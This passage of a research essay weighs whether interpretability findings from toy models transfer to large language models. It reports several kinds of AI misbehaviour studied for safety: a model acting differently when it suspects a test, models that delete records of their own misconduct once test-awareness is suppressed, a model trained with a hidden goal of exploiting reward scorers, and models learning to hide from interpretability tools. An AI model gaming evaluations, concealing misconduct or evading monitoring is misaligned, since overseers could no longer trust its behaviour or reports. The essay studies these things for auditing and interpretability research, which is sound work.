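The toy models were best at predicting that a component would exist, and much worse at predicting how much it would matter. Induction heads and circular number representations both turned up in models with billions of parameters. But in the two-layer attention-only model, no other mechanism for in-context learning was comparable to induction heads. A larger model has room for several mechanisms that do similar things, and a toy model with only one of them cannot show which will dominate. This suggests reading "transformers do X by Y" as "Y is one of the ways transformers do X" until someone has tested the effect of removing Y from a large model.

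The cases also fit the view that findings are more likely to transfer when the small and large models share a training objective. The regression networks, unlike the induction-head models, were not trained to predict text, and their mechanism has the least support in language models. Modular addition is a partial exception, because a network trained on this artificial task represented numbers in a way later found in language models. The finding may have transferred because decimal notation also involves remainders.

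Rules about when a mechanism appears could be more useful than the mechanism itself, because researchers can see from them what to vary. The rule that induction heads need at least two layers held across all the ordinary transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a more precise rule from a simplified transformer. Under this rule, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. If language models followed even a rough version of it, that would be good evidence that the toy model had captured what causes induction heads to appear.

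Sometimes little more than the name of a mechanism carries over from small models to large ones. Researchers now write about "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA whatever words fill it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested whether function vectors can replace these heads in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on the pattern ABA, and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the symbolic induction heads removed, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA, so the vector replaced them completely for one pattern and only partly for the other. These heads may be a more sophisticated form of the original mechanism, or they may have little in common with it except that both continue patterns. The shared name makes the toy result look more general than anyone has shown.

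Counting well-known cases is a poor way to estimate how often toy results transfer, because few researchers would write a paper to report that an obscure mechanism is missing from a large model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small networks yield 100 mechanisms and 20 of them also occur in large models. If researchers publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the literature will contain 16 of each, and a reader will think that half of all toy mechanisms transfer.

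Some selection works in the other direction, because famous claims attract critics. Yin and Steinhardt, and Shen and colleagues, both chose prominent hypotheses to test. But a claim usually becomes famous because it already looks promising, so even the claims that failed published tests are probably better than average. Researchers also tend to find the mechanisms they learned to look for from toy models. Someone who searches a language model for circles has a good chance of finding them and may miss a mechanism that hasn't appeared in any toy model.

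## Whether direct study of large models gives better evidence

Nearly everyone in the dispute over toy models agrees that researchers should test claims about a frontier model in that model whenever they can, but this assumes they have a reliable test. Interpretability methods sometimes produce convincing but wrong accounts of large models, and a direct test that often gives false positives can be weaker evidence than a good toy result. Toy models are also one of the few ways to detect such errors.

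### An audit that needed the real model

The DeepMind team's main example of successful direct work is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic gave the model 100 prompts that each offered an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting records of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model never misbehaved, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 did about 11% of the time. But in over 80% of its responses, the new model remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it may have misbehaved less only because it was better at recognising tests.

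Anthropic's researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent an awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, one was the activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario minus those for a sentence announcing a real one. The researchers then pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time while it responded to the 100 prompts.

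All 14 changes made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, up to 8–9% of the time, though most produced a rate of 1–5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard against ten random SAE features and saw no misbehaviour, so a strong disturbance alone was not enough to cause it. The effect also depended on the prompts, with misbehaviour rising from zero to a few percent on a set about sabotaging research but staying at zero on a set about financial crimes.

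A toy model could not have supplied this result. Anthropic wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not identify its situation as a possible test, and that depended on what the model had learned about tests, companies, and right and wrong. A small network has not learned enough to identify a possible test. A model organism trained to behave well only in tests would have shown that a model can behave this way, but not whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

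The audit is less clear about why the steering worked. One of the directions might have combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, so that steering against it weakened both. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thinks it is less likely because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. In one response the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual deliberation, which might mean that the steering had damaged its reasoning. Some of the SAE features also predicted misbehaviour when an earlier version of the model was not being steered, but only weakly.

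Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why such doubts are hard to settle. They distinguish three questions: whether an activation accompanies a behaviour, whether changing the activation changes the behaviour, and what the model would have done on a particular occasion if the activation had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. Anthropic's experiment answers the second question for the prompts it used. "The model behaved well on this prompt because it suspected a test" is a claim of the third kind, and Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely unverifiable unless researchers have controlled data to check them against. An auditor may not need to answer the third question, since learning that a model's good behaviour is partly fragile is already useful.

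### Good scores from random networks

Without ground truth, researchers have to judge an SAE trained on a language model's activations indirectly. In one common method, they have a language model describe a feature based on text where it is active, then use that description to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the SAE seems to have found something the original model learned.

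Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, the features scored about as well as features from the trained models. Scores were near chance when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

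A likely explanation is that text already has the kind of structure that SAEs are designed to find. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve the differences between words. Most features from the random networks responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. So the SAEs did find more in the trained models, but the usual scores did not measure the difference.

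*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a complementary experiment, in which the researchers left the language model unchanged and fixed part of the SAE at or near random values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 on descriptions of features, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit the model's answers.

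Testing the scoring method only on tiny language models would not have revealed the problem with descriptions, and researchers would have trusted the method too much on larger models. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and the scores differed clearly between the two. Heap and colleagues also found that small random models scored relatively poorly, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

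### Attention heads that pass the usual checks

Researchers often conclude that an attention head has a role in a behaviour if removing the head damages the behaviour, if they can read information about the task from its activations, and if restoring those activations repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a harder test, which copies the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carries the instruction to add, the model should then add.

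Quirke studied three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising for adding and subtracting clock times, because restoring its activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt also more than tripled the probability of the addition answer. But copying them from another subtraction prompt made the addition answer nearly four times as probable. The head seems to have carried something general about the context rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed.

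Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and does not conclude that the models have no portable instruction. One could be in an MLP or spread over several heads. A transfer test can also fail because the method is too weak. Quirke checked this partly with a toy model, a two-layer transformer that adds and subtracts modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the toy model developed a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. However, the signal was in the residual stream, so the check does not show that the method would detect one carried by attention heads.

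Researchers call convincing but misleading results like this interpretability illusions. Quirke cites one from 2023, in which changing part of a model's activations changes the answer through a route the model does not normally use, so the experiment succeeds without revealing how the model usually finds its answer. The pruned circuits that followed a nonsense rule in small weight-sparse models are another example.

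### Large models on narrow tasks

Quirke's questions came from fixed templates, with only 25 items for each kind of task. Many studies of language model circuits are similarly narrow, so it's reasonable to ask how much realism they gain from using a large model.

In an online discussion of such studies, one interpretability researcher suggested that it might be better to train a toy model on the narrow task. A large model probably has many circuits that overlap with the one under study, and most of them stay inactive on a narrow set of prompts, so an explanation that looks complete on those prompts may fail on other text. A toy model is trained only on the task, so an explanation that covers all its training data is more likely to be true of the network. It remains unclear what researchers can learn about real models from the toy model, but that limitation is at least obvious.

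A researcher at Redwood mostly agreed and gave the task with John and Mary as an example. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, the researcher doubted that sentences in exactly that form mattered much for the model. GPT-2 Small's circuit for them may not be much more interesting than the circuit of a small transformer trained only on such sentences, the kind of network Adhikari later studied.

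The Redwood researcher also argued for studying narrow behaviour in a large model when we want to know why it does something strange in a few situations, because the answer probably involves what it does in many others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests is an example, since the model had to learn elsewhere what a contrived situation looks like. So the argument for toys works when researchers choose a task mainly because it is easy to study and the large model adds little except size, but not when they need to explain the large model's own behaviour.

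### When a tool substitutes its own mechanism

Researchers often trace a computation through a language model by replacing its MLPs with transcoders, which approximate the MLPs' outputs using only a few features at a time. Connections between these features are easier to follow than connections between neurons. But a transcoder may compute those outputs differently from the MLP it replaces, and nobody has an independent account of how the language model's MLP works to check the transcoder against.

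*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a network whose method is known. The network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using one neuron per number to pass on positive values and another to flip the sign of negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer, although the network itself did not treat that list differently from any other.

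The sparsity penalty caused this, because a faithful transcoder needs three active features to handle the repeated list, while one that has memorised the list needs only one. The memorising transcoder can stop matching the network when the input changes. Suppose the strength of its memorising feature is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, so that it equals 1 for the repeated list. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network lowers only its first output, but the feature's strength also falls to 0.9, which lowers its contribution to all three outputs.

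Olah proposed a remedy based on the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, each output depends only on its own input, but memorisation makes the transcoder's first three outputs depend on one another's inputs as well. A penalty on differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real network removed the memorising feature and left only slight distortions elsewhere.

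Olah expects an exact match to be the wrong aim in a language model, because superposition probably adds many small entries to the Jacobian that don't need explaining. The note is preliminary and does not test the remedy in a language model, though it mentions that colleagues were working on how these ideas relate to real models. It does suggest where to look for problems, since training data for language models also contain passages that appear many times, such as software licences.

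In 2026 another group found a different failure in cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of all later layers, so a feature that persists through the model needs to appear only once. The group chose the weights of a small two-layer network by hand so that it would compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

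where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

If *a* and *b* differ, one of the first two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both neurons are 0. The last two neurons do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

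The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Its eight working features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs whose answer is true and wrote the final answer directly. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network needs only one step, but the network fails without the second. Ordinary transcoders, which have a separate set of features for each layer, found both steps.

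The sparsity penalty was again responsible. It applies mainly to having features active, so a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little extra penalty. Writing equally strongly to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, while using four separate features would incur about four times the penalty, so training favours doing everything early.

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their features in early layers. The group trained one on GPT-2 Small, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders with matching training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the model's predictions to features in the first two layers, while ordinary ones attributed a comparable share to each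 layer.

The two tools also produced different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, where the word "sell" follows a list of other verbs. The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for words related to selling. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them. Steering against these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the group had made up. The group found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder, whose account made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

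The verb features are decent evidence that the cross-layer transcoder left something out. But the group admits that the transcoder might be right about the licence, because nobody knows how Gemma does it. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma also came from different developers, so they may have differed for other reasons. The toy network may exaggerate the problem too, since a lookup table for its 16 possible inputs is small. Even so, the toy network explained why a cross-layer transcoder might skip steps and correctly predicted what this would look like in a language model. A researcher who finds a suspiciously short path with a cross-layer transcoder now has a reason to disrupt the intermediate layers and see whether the answer changes.

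### Benchmarks with known features

Toy data can also reveal faults in the scores researchers use to compare tools. The largest recent example is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and designed to resemble a language model's. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to appear together, and some appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

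They measured how well each SAE feature detected the true feature it matched best, using a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best SAE design scored about 0.88 out of 1, while linear probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.97. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar gap in language models, but that gap could have arisen because the models don't store concepts as directions. Here every feature was a direction by construction, so the gap was due to the SAEs.

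The matching pursuit SAE reproduced the activations best but was poor at detecting the true features. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the true features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while the features it learned got worse, apparently because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Researchers could not have separated these two effects in a language model, because that requires a list of the true features and control over how much they overlap.

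*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial data to check the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. One score measures how well an SAE can remove a bias. Researchers train a probe on skewed data, for example data in which every doctor is a man, then delete the SAE features most associated with gender and see how much of the bias disappears. Chanin compared a perfect SAE, built from the true features, with 35 trained ones. At the standard setting, 11 of the trained SAEs had better bias scores than the perfect one.

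Chanin also followed SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. At some settings, the bias score and a related one fell as training went on, as though the SAEs were getting worse. This suggested that the scores were faulty, but longer training might also have harmed the SAEs. The perfect SAE rules out a similar explanation for its own bias score, because no SAE can be better than one with the true features. Another score, which measures how well a few SAE features can classify text, agreed much better with the true quality of the artificial SAEs and was among the most consistent on Gemma. Chanin still warns that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a score is correct for language models.

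### Planted programs and planted goals

SAE benchmarks test whether a tool can find features, but testing whether it can find a computation requires a network that runs a known program. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. If a method for finding circuits works, it should recover the program.

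However, compiled weights look very unlike trained ones, so a method might work on them for the wrong reasons. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of networks trained so that certain parts of each would carry out the steps of a known program and the other parts would not affect the answer. Each network therefore has a known circuit, but its weights come from gradient descent.

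Auditing games apply the idea to whole language models. In the best-known one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI responses during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three discovered it, and the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not. Although part of the task was a text search, this is a better test of an auditing method than any audit of an ordinary model, because Marks and colleagues could tell whether the teams were right.

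Model organisms could also help answer the question that Anthropic left open about Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project that trained model organisms to act differently when they are being evaluated. With such a model, researchers know what behaviour steering should bring out. They could also choose a morally neutral difference in behaviour, such as how the model formats its code. If suppressing the model's awareness of tests still changed the formatting, they would have good reason to think the method does not work only by weakening the model's ethics.

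### Whether planted structure is easier to find

All these tests depend on planted structure resembling what networks learn by themselves. If planted structure is easier to find, a tool can pass the tests and still fail on a real model.

Some evidence supports this worry. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers is easy to explain, but ARC could not explain a smaller network trained to do the same task. The results of SAE tests also depend heavily on the planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that earlier tests typically used only about two features per dimension, which makes the features easier to recover. The table compares Conjecture's early test with the two in that paper.

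| Planted features | Recovered by the best design | Recovered by the other three designs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per dimension (Conjecture) | Nearly all | No others tested |
| 32 per dimension, equally common | 99.9% | Almost none |
| 32 per dimension, some much rarer than others | 43% | 7–9% |

A researcher who saw only the first row would have expected SAEs to do well on language models. The last row is closest to what people see in practice, where some features are very rare. In that row, every design mainly found the most common features. Making the planted data more realistic made the SAEs look worse, as we would expect if the objection is right.

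The best evidence on the other side is that realistic artificial data can reproduce how tools behave on language models. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, the tool designs that did well or badly were the same ones as on real language models. One design found good features despite poor reconstruction, as it does on real models. The main pattern held when they changed how often features appeared and how strongly they were related. But they already knew the language model results, which makes the match weaker evidence. They also admit that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much those features overlap, which makes it hard to choose realistic settings.

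Different benchmarks can also rank SAE designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, found the best features on the data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso but were among the three designs that recovered only 7–9% in the other test. The two tests used different measures and different kinds of data. Until researchers know which test more closely resembles a language model, choosing an SAE design based on either ranking would be unwise.

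Almost no comparison is possible for hidden goals, because nobody has found a language model with a hidden goal that arose by itself and whose content is known independently. Awareness of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is perhaps the closest case, since Anthropic did not plant it. Only some of the 14 directions led to misbehaviour when suppressed, and the SAE features explained only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour. Anthropic suspects that awareness of tests and the tendency to behave well are both complex and involve many directions. A model organism trained to follow one secret rule may be much simpler inside, and a tool that finds the rule may work far less well on traits like these.

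## How research groups divide their effort, and why

Two researchers can agree on how strongly a toy result supports a claim about a frontier model and still plan very different work for the year. One might work at a company that trains frontier models and expect AGI by 2028, while the other shares a university computing cluster and expects the field to have decades. Their plans differ because they have different timelines, equipment and views of what everyone else is doing, and no experiment on a toy model would resolve those differences.

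### What the groups work on

Google DeepMind's team has moved a long way towards production models. Its companion post on where interpretability can help begins with a "science of misalignment", which means working out rigorously why a model took a harmful action. Engels, a member of the team, has posted some of its informal updates from 2026, and several concern Gemini. One reports that many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team still likes model organisms built to show one specific property, but it is less keen on those meant as general stand-ins for a misaligned future model.

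Anthropic studies toy models, small language models and production models at the same time. A team of five led by Jack Lindsey helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Over the same period, colleagues published toy models of interference weights and of unfaithful transcoders, and then a study of a one-layer language model. Much of this small-scale work is about faults in tools that Anthropic also uses on Claude, so it is partly a way to maintain those tools.

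OpenAI's best-known recent contribution is its weight-sparse transformers, which are small models built to be understood. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* presents Gao's personal opinion, not the company's plan. When a commenter welcomed OpenAI and DeepMind's complementary approaches, Gao replied that the essay did not necessarily represent the interpretability team.

ARC works on theory and very small networks, for the same reasons it built AlgZoo. Goodfire is harder to classify. It split up the parameters of a four-layer language model, but in early 2026 it also published work on reducing hallucinations, on whether models' written reasoning is a performance, and on discovering new materials. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a first-person essay by Eric Ho, recommends testing methods on scientific models. One of these is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute (no relation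 to ARC) trained on genomes. Goodfire's researchers could read a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations, and biologists already know roughly what that tree looks like. Such a model is far too complicated to be a toy, but researchers can check some of what they find in it.

The groups are also less separate than they appear from their manifestos. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote *The Circuits Research Landscape* with Nanda of DeepMind and researchers from Goodfire.

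Academic groups vary most in how they divide their effort. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, sorts one university lab's research into three kinds: catching models that conceal what they know, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. DeepMind's proxy tasks mostly serve the first. Bau thinks the second is the most important and that the field does too little of it. The lab's examples are mostly studies of pretrained language models, so an academic can defend curiosity without defending toy models.

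Researchers still regularly use small models in late 2026. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses GPT-2 Small for three tasks, a four-layer attention-only model for a fourth, and InterpBench's networks with known computations for the rest. It repeats its experiments with 30 random seeds, which is much easier at this size. *Pando* (2026) describes 720 versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, each fine-tuned to follow a known decision rule. The researchers chose that model because it allowed fast iteration and others had already built SAEs and circuit-tracing tools for it. Such convenience probably explains much of what people study.

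### How many papers study small models

The one useful count of which models interpretability papers study is old. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a survey of the field. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. Much stronger open models were available by then.

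The count supports the impression that interpretability researchers mostly worked on weak models, at least until 2024. It sorts models by test score and doesn't separate a network trained to add from a weak language model, so it doesn't show how much of the work used toy models. Nobody seems to have published a later count, or one that divides papers by number of parameters. Claims in 2026 that the field does too much or too little toy work therefore rest on impressions.

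Barez and colleagues don't try to say what the division should be. They compare six approaches to the field on several dimensions, three of which bear on where to put effort:

| Approach | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that work without full understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long | Low | High |
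| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping behaviour through training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by automated pipelines | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Ambitious interpretability gets "high" for robustness to deception, but that rating must refer to the complete understanding it aims for, which nobody has achieved for any language model. Barez and colleagues say ambitious interpretability's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not transfer to frontier models. They call allocating resources among the six an open, non-technical challenge.

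### How much time is left

In December 2025 Google DeepMind wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It gave particular weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years, because it considered that case the most important to influence and because findings about today's models would then be more likely to apply to the dangerous ones.

Forecast timelines have since shortened. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's unanimous forecast is now that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%.

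Deadlines like these weaken the case for slow projects. Suppose a one-year project will certainly finish before AGI, and a five-year project would be three times as valuable, but only if it also finishes before AGI. The five-year project is then the better choice only if the chance of having five years is above one third. On the AI Futures Project's view, that chance is presumably well below one third. A plan to fully understand one-layer models, then two-layer models, then four-layer models looks hopeless on such a schedule unless AI systems do most of the work.

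But research on small models isn't always slow. A researcher can train a tiny network, test an idea and discard it within a week, which is hard to do with a frontier model. Short timelines are a reason against programmes that aim for complete understanding, most of which happen to use small models. They are a much weaker reason against a quick toy experiment that checks whether a tool can be trusted.

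The fast methods may also fail, for instance because models learn to hide what the tools detect. Someone who expects this may prefer the slow project despite its smaller chance of being finished. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued instead that short timelines are a reason for researchers to consider moving into policy to secure longer ones.

### Whether the knowledge will last

Gao thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, and so wants knowledge that applies beyond them. On this view, a safety method that works for unknown reasons is like a program that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran. It may break at any time, without warning.

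DeepMind replies that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so studying those is sensible. If AGI comes later and looks different, the team expects researchers who study whatever is at the frontier to adapt. The team also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which knowledge will transfer, and says that much interpretability work wouldn't transfer anyway.

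Facts about one production model go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is already more than a year old, and knowing which of its 14 directions mattered most is of little use now. The method from that audit, suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested and watching what it does, is still useful. Superposition, studied in a toy model in 2022, has stayed relevant through several generations of models. But the regular shapes found in the same toy model have not turned out to matter much, so studying a toy model doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge either.

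### Who can get at the models

For most researchers outside the large companies, the choice depends partly on what they can run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped lab at about 70 billion parameters. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to load at 16-bit precision, spread over several machines. At the same precision, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about six terabytes. Outside researchers can't run the leading closed models themselves, however much hardware they have, because the developers don't release the weights.

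Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment, such as setting three neurons to a high value, and sends it to run remotely alongside other people's. This spares each lab the cost of hosting the model. NDIF doesn't give access to closed models, and labs face other difficulties besides running a model.

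Studying how a mechanism forms also requires snapshots from training, and preferably several training runs. Trott, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, acknowledges that most models come with neither. The available models also aren't representative of possible models, because developers choose which to build for commercial or research reasons. Trott thinks fixing this would probably take coordination between institutions. Until then, researchers who study training will tend to use Pythia and other small models, whatever they think of toy models.

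DeepMind believes its approach applies outside the companies too. Simple methods need less computing power, and new models keep creating problems on which nobody has yet tried the standard tools. Anyone can do some of this work in a chat window by changing a prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. These points are fair, but the most valuable material stays inside the companies. DeepMind's team could read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, and Lindsey's team could examine new Claude models before almost anyone else. Outsiders who copy these teams' topics without their access may do worse than those who pick a question they can answer using a small model.

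### Rare discoveries

Some people object to DeepMind's habit of asking in advance what research is for, more than to its choice of models. In the comments on DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to answer that question in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before inventing it. Ngo thinks that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from work that could lead to such breakthroughs.

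Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental approaches, and that many people expect them to reduce the risk from AI substantially. Ngo then narrowed the claim, saying that incremental engineering might well reduce risk, but that this would take luck and the work could just as easily do harm. Ngo thought work aimed at fundamental understanding was more reliably good, and counted mechanistic interpretability as one of only about two such areas in AI safety. Shah accepted that any line of work might backfire but still expected the engineering to help a great deal on balance. By the end they were arguing about how to act when nobody is sure whether an action helps, a question that has little to do with neural networks.

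Bau makes a similar case with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground the same glass into a better telescope, sold the Venetian senate on its military value, and then pointed it at Jupiter for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the planets for years and was hardly idle. Bau agreed and edited the post. The corrected story is closer to DeepMind's advice, since a researcher with a big question in mind is not just following whatever turns up.

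The story also doesn't support toy models in particular, since Galileo looked at the real planets. An argument for curiosity supports open-ended work in general, including the work Lindsey's team does on Claude. To justify toy models specifically, someone would have to add that small networks are where surprises are likely to be found.

There is some evidence for that. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, which are rivals to the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues were studying a two-layer transformer, not trying to improve state space models. However, the discovery helped make AI more capable, so it is an awkward example for people concerned about safety. Another commenter raised a similar worry with Ngo, asking whether curiosity had produced dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo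 replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning advanced by setting that goal aside to pursue measurable results.

How much weight to give rare successes depends on whether a single researcher or a whole field is choosing. *80,000 Hours* host Rob Wiblin describes Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious work could change the whole situation, for instance by guaranteeing that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and that there is no apparent way for pragmatic work to do so. Suppose each ambitious project has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A researcher who completes five will probably never have one, but a field that completes 100 has a 63% chance of at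 least one. That assumes the projects fail for unrelated reasons, and they may all fail together if they all depend on small networks resembling large ones.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now do much of this research. Goodfire was already using agents for interpretability in 2025, and one of the DeepMind updates reports that extremely simple agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. Agents help with both kinds of work, because they can read more transcripts from a production model than any human team could, and they can train and analyse thousands of small networks.

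Automation probably helps more with toy models, where answers are easier to check. An agent that proposes an explanation of an addition network can test it on every possible input and try again. Nobody has such a test for a frontier model, and Barez and colleagues warn that an automated pipeline can repeat one systematic error across every feature it describes. Checking can be a problem even for a model with 432 parameters, as the suspiciously exact accuracy of the supposed solution to AlgZoo shows.

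As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues propose running automated pipelines on features or mechanisms that researchers already understand, and reporting the error rate. Small networks with known computations are the obvious source of these test cases. So automation creates a new use for toy models in calibrating the agents that study large models, even if people stop studying toys for their own sake.

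The prospect of automation also affects what to do first. If AI systems will soon do a piece of research better and for less money, people might as well leave it to them and spend their own time on what can't wait, such as auditing a model before its release. But someone will then have to judge whether the AI systems' explanations are right. A commenter on Gao's essay also suggests that doing ambitious work now might help people automate such work later.

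### One more researcher, or the whole field

Google DeepMind mainly argues that the next researcher to choose a topic is likely to do more good by working on a safety-relevant task on a modern model. It also says that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Bau and Ngo mainly defend a kind of research they think the field must not lose, so all three could be right.

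The best division of researchers depends on how valuable each area is and how many people already work in it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 80 in basic science and 20 in pragmatic work, and the value of each area grows with the square root of the number of people in it, because researchers take the best projects first. If the two areas matter equally, one more person adds twice as much value in pragmatic work as in basic science, and the best division is 50 in each. But if basic science is twice as valuable for the same number of people, 80 and 20 is already the best division.

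The advice therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. DeepMind suspects that curiosity-driven science is over-represented because researchers enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. In a field that small, a crowded topic could become neglected within a year if a few dozen people switched to other work.

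Researchers might well change direction together. One long-standing critic blamed a culture of genius worship for the years in which ambitious interpretability dominated. If people follow prominent researchers that closely, advice meant for one additional researcher will reach everyone at once, and the field may overshoot. Yogesh describes another way this could happen. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if reviewers judge them only by whether they beat less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

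### Two rules for using toys

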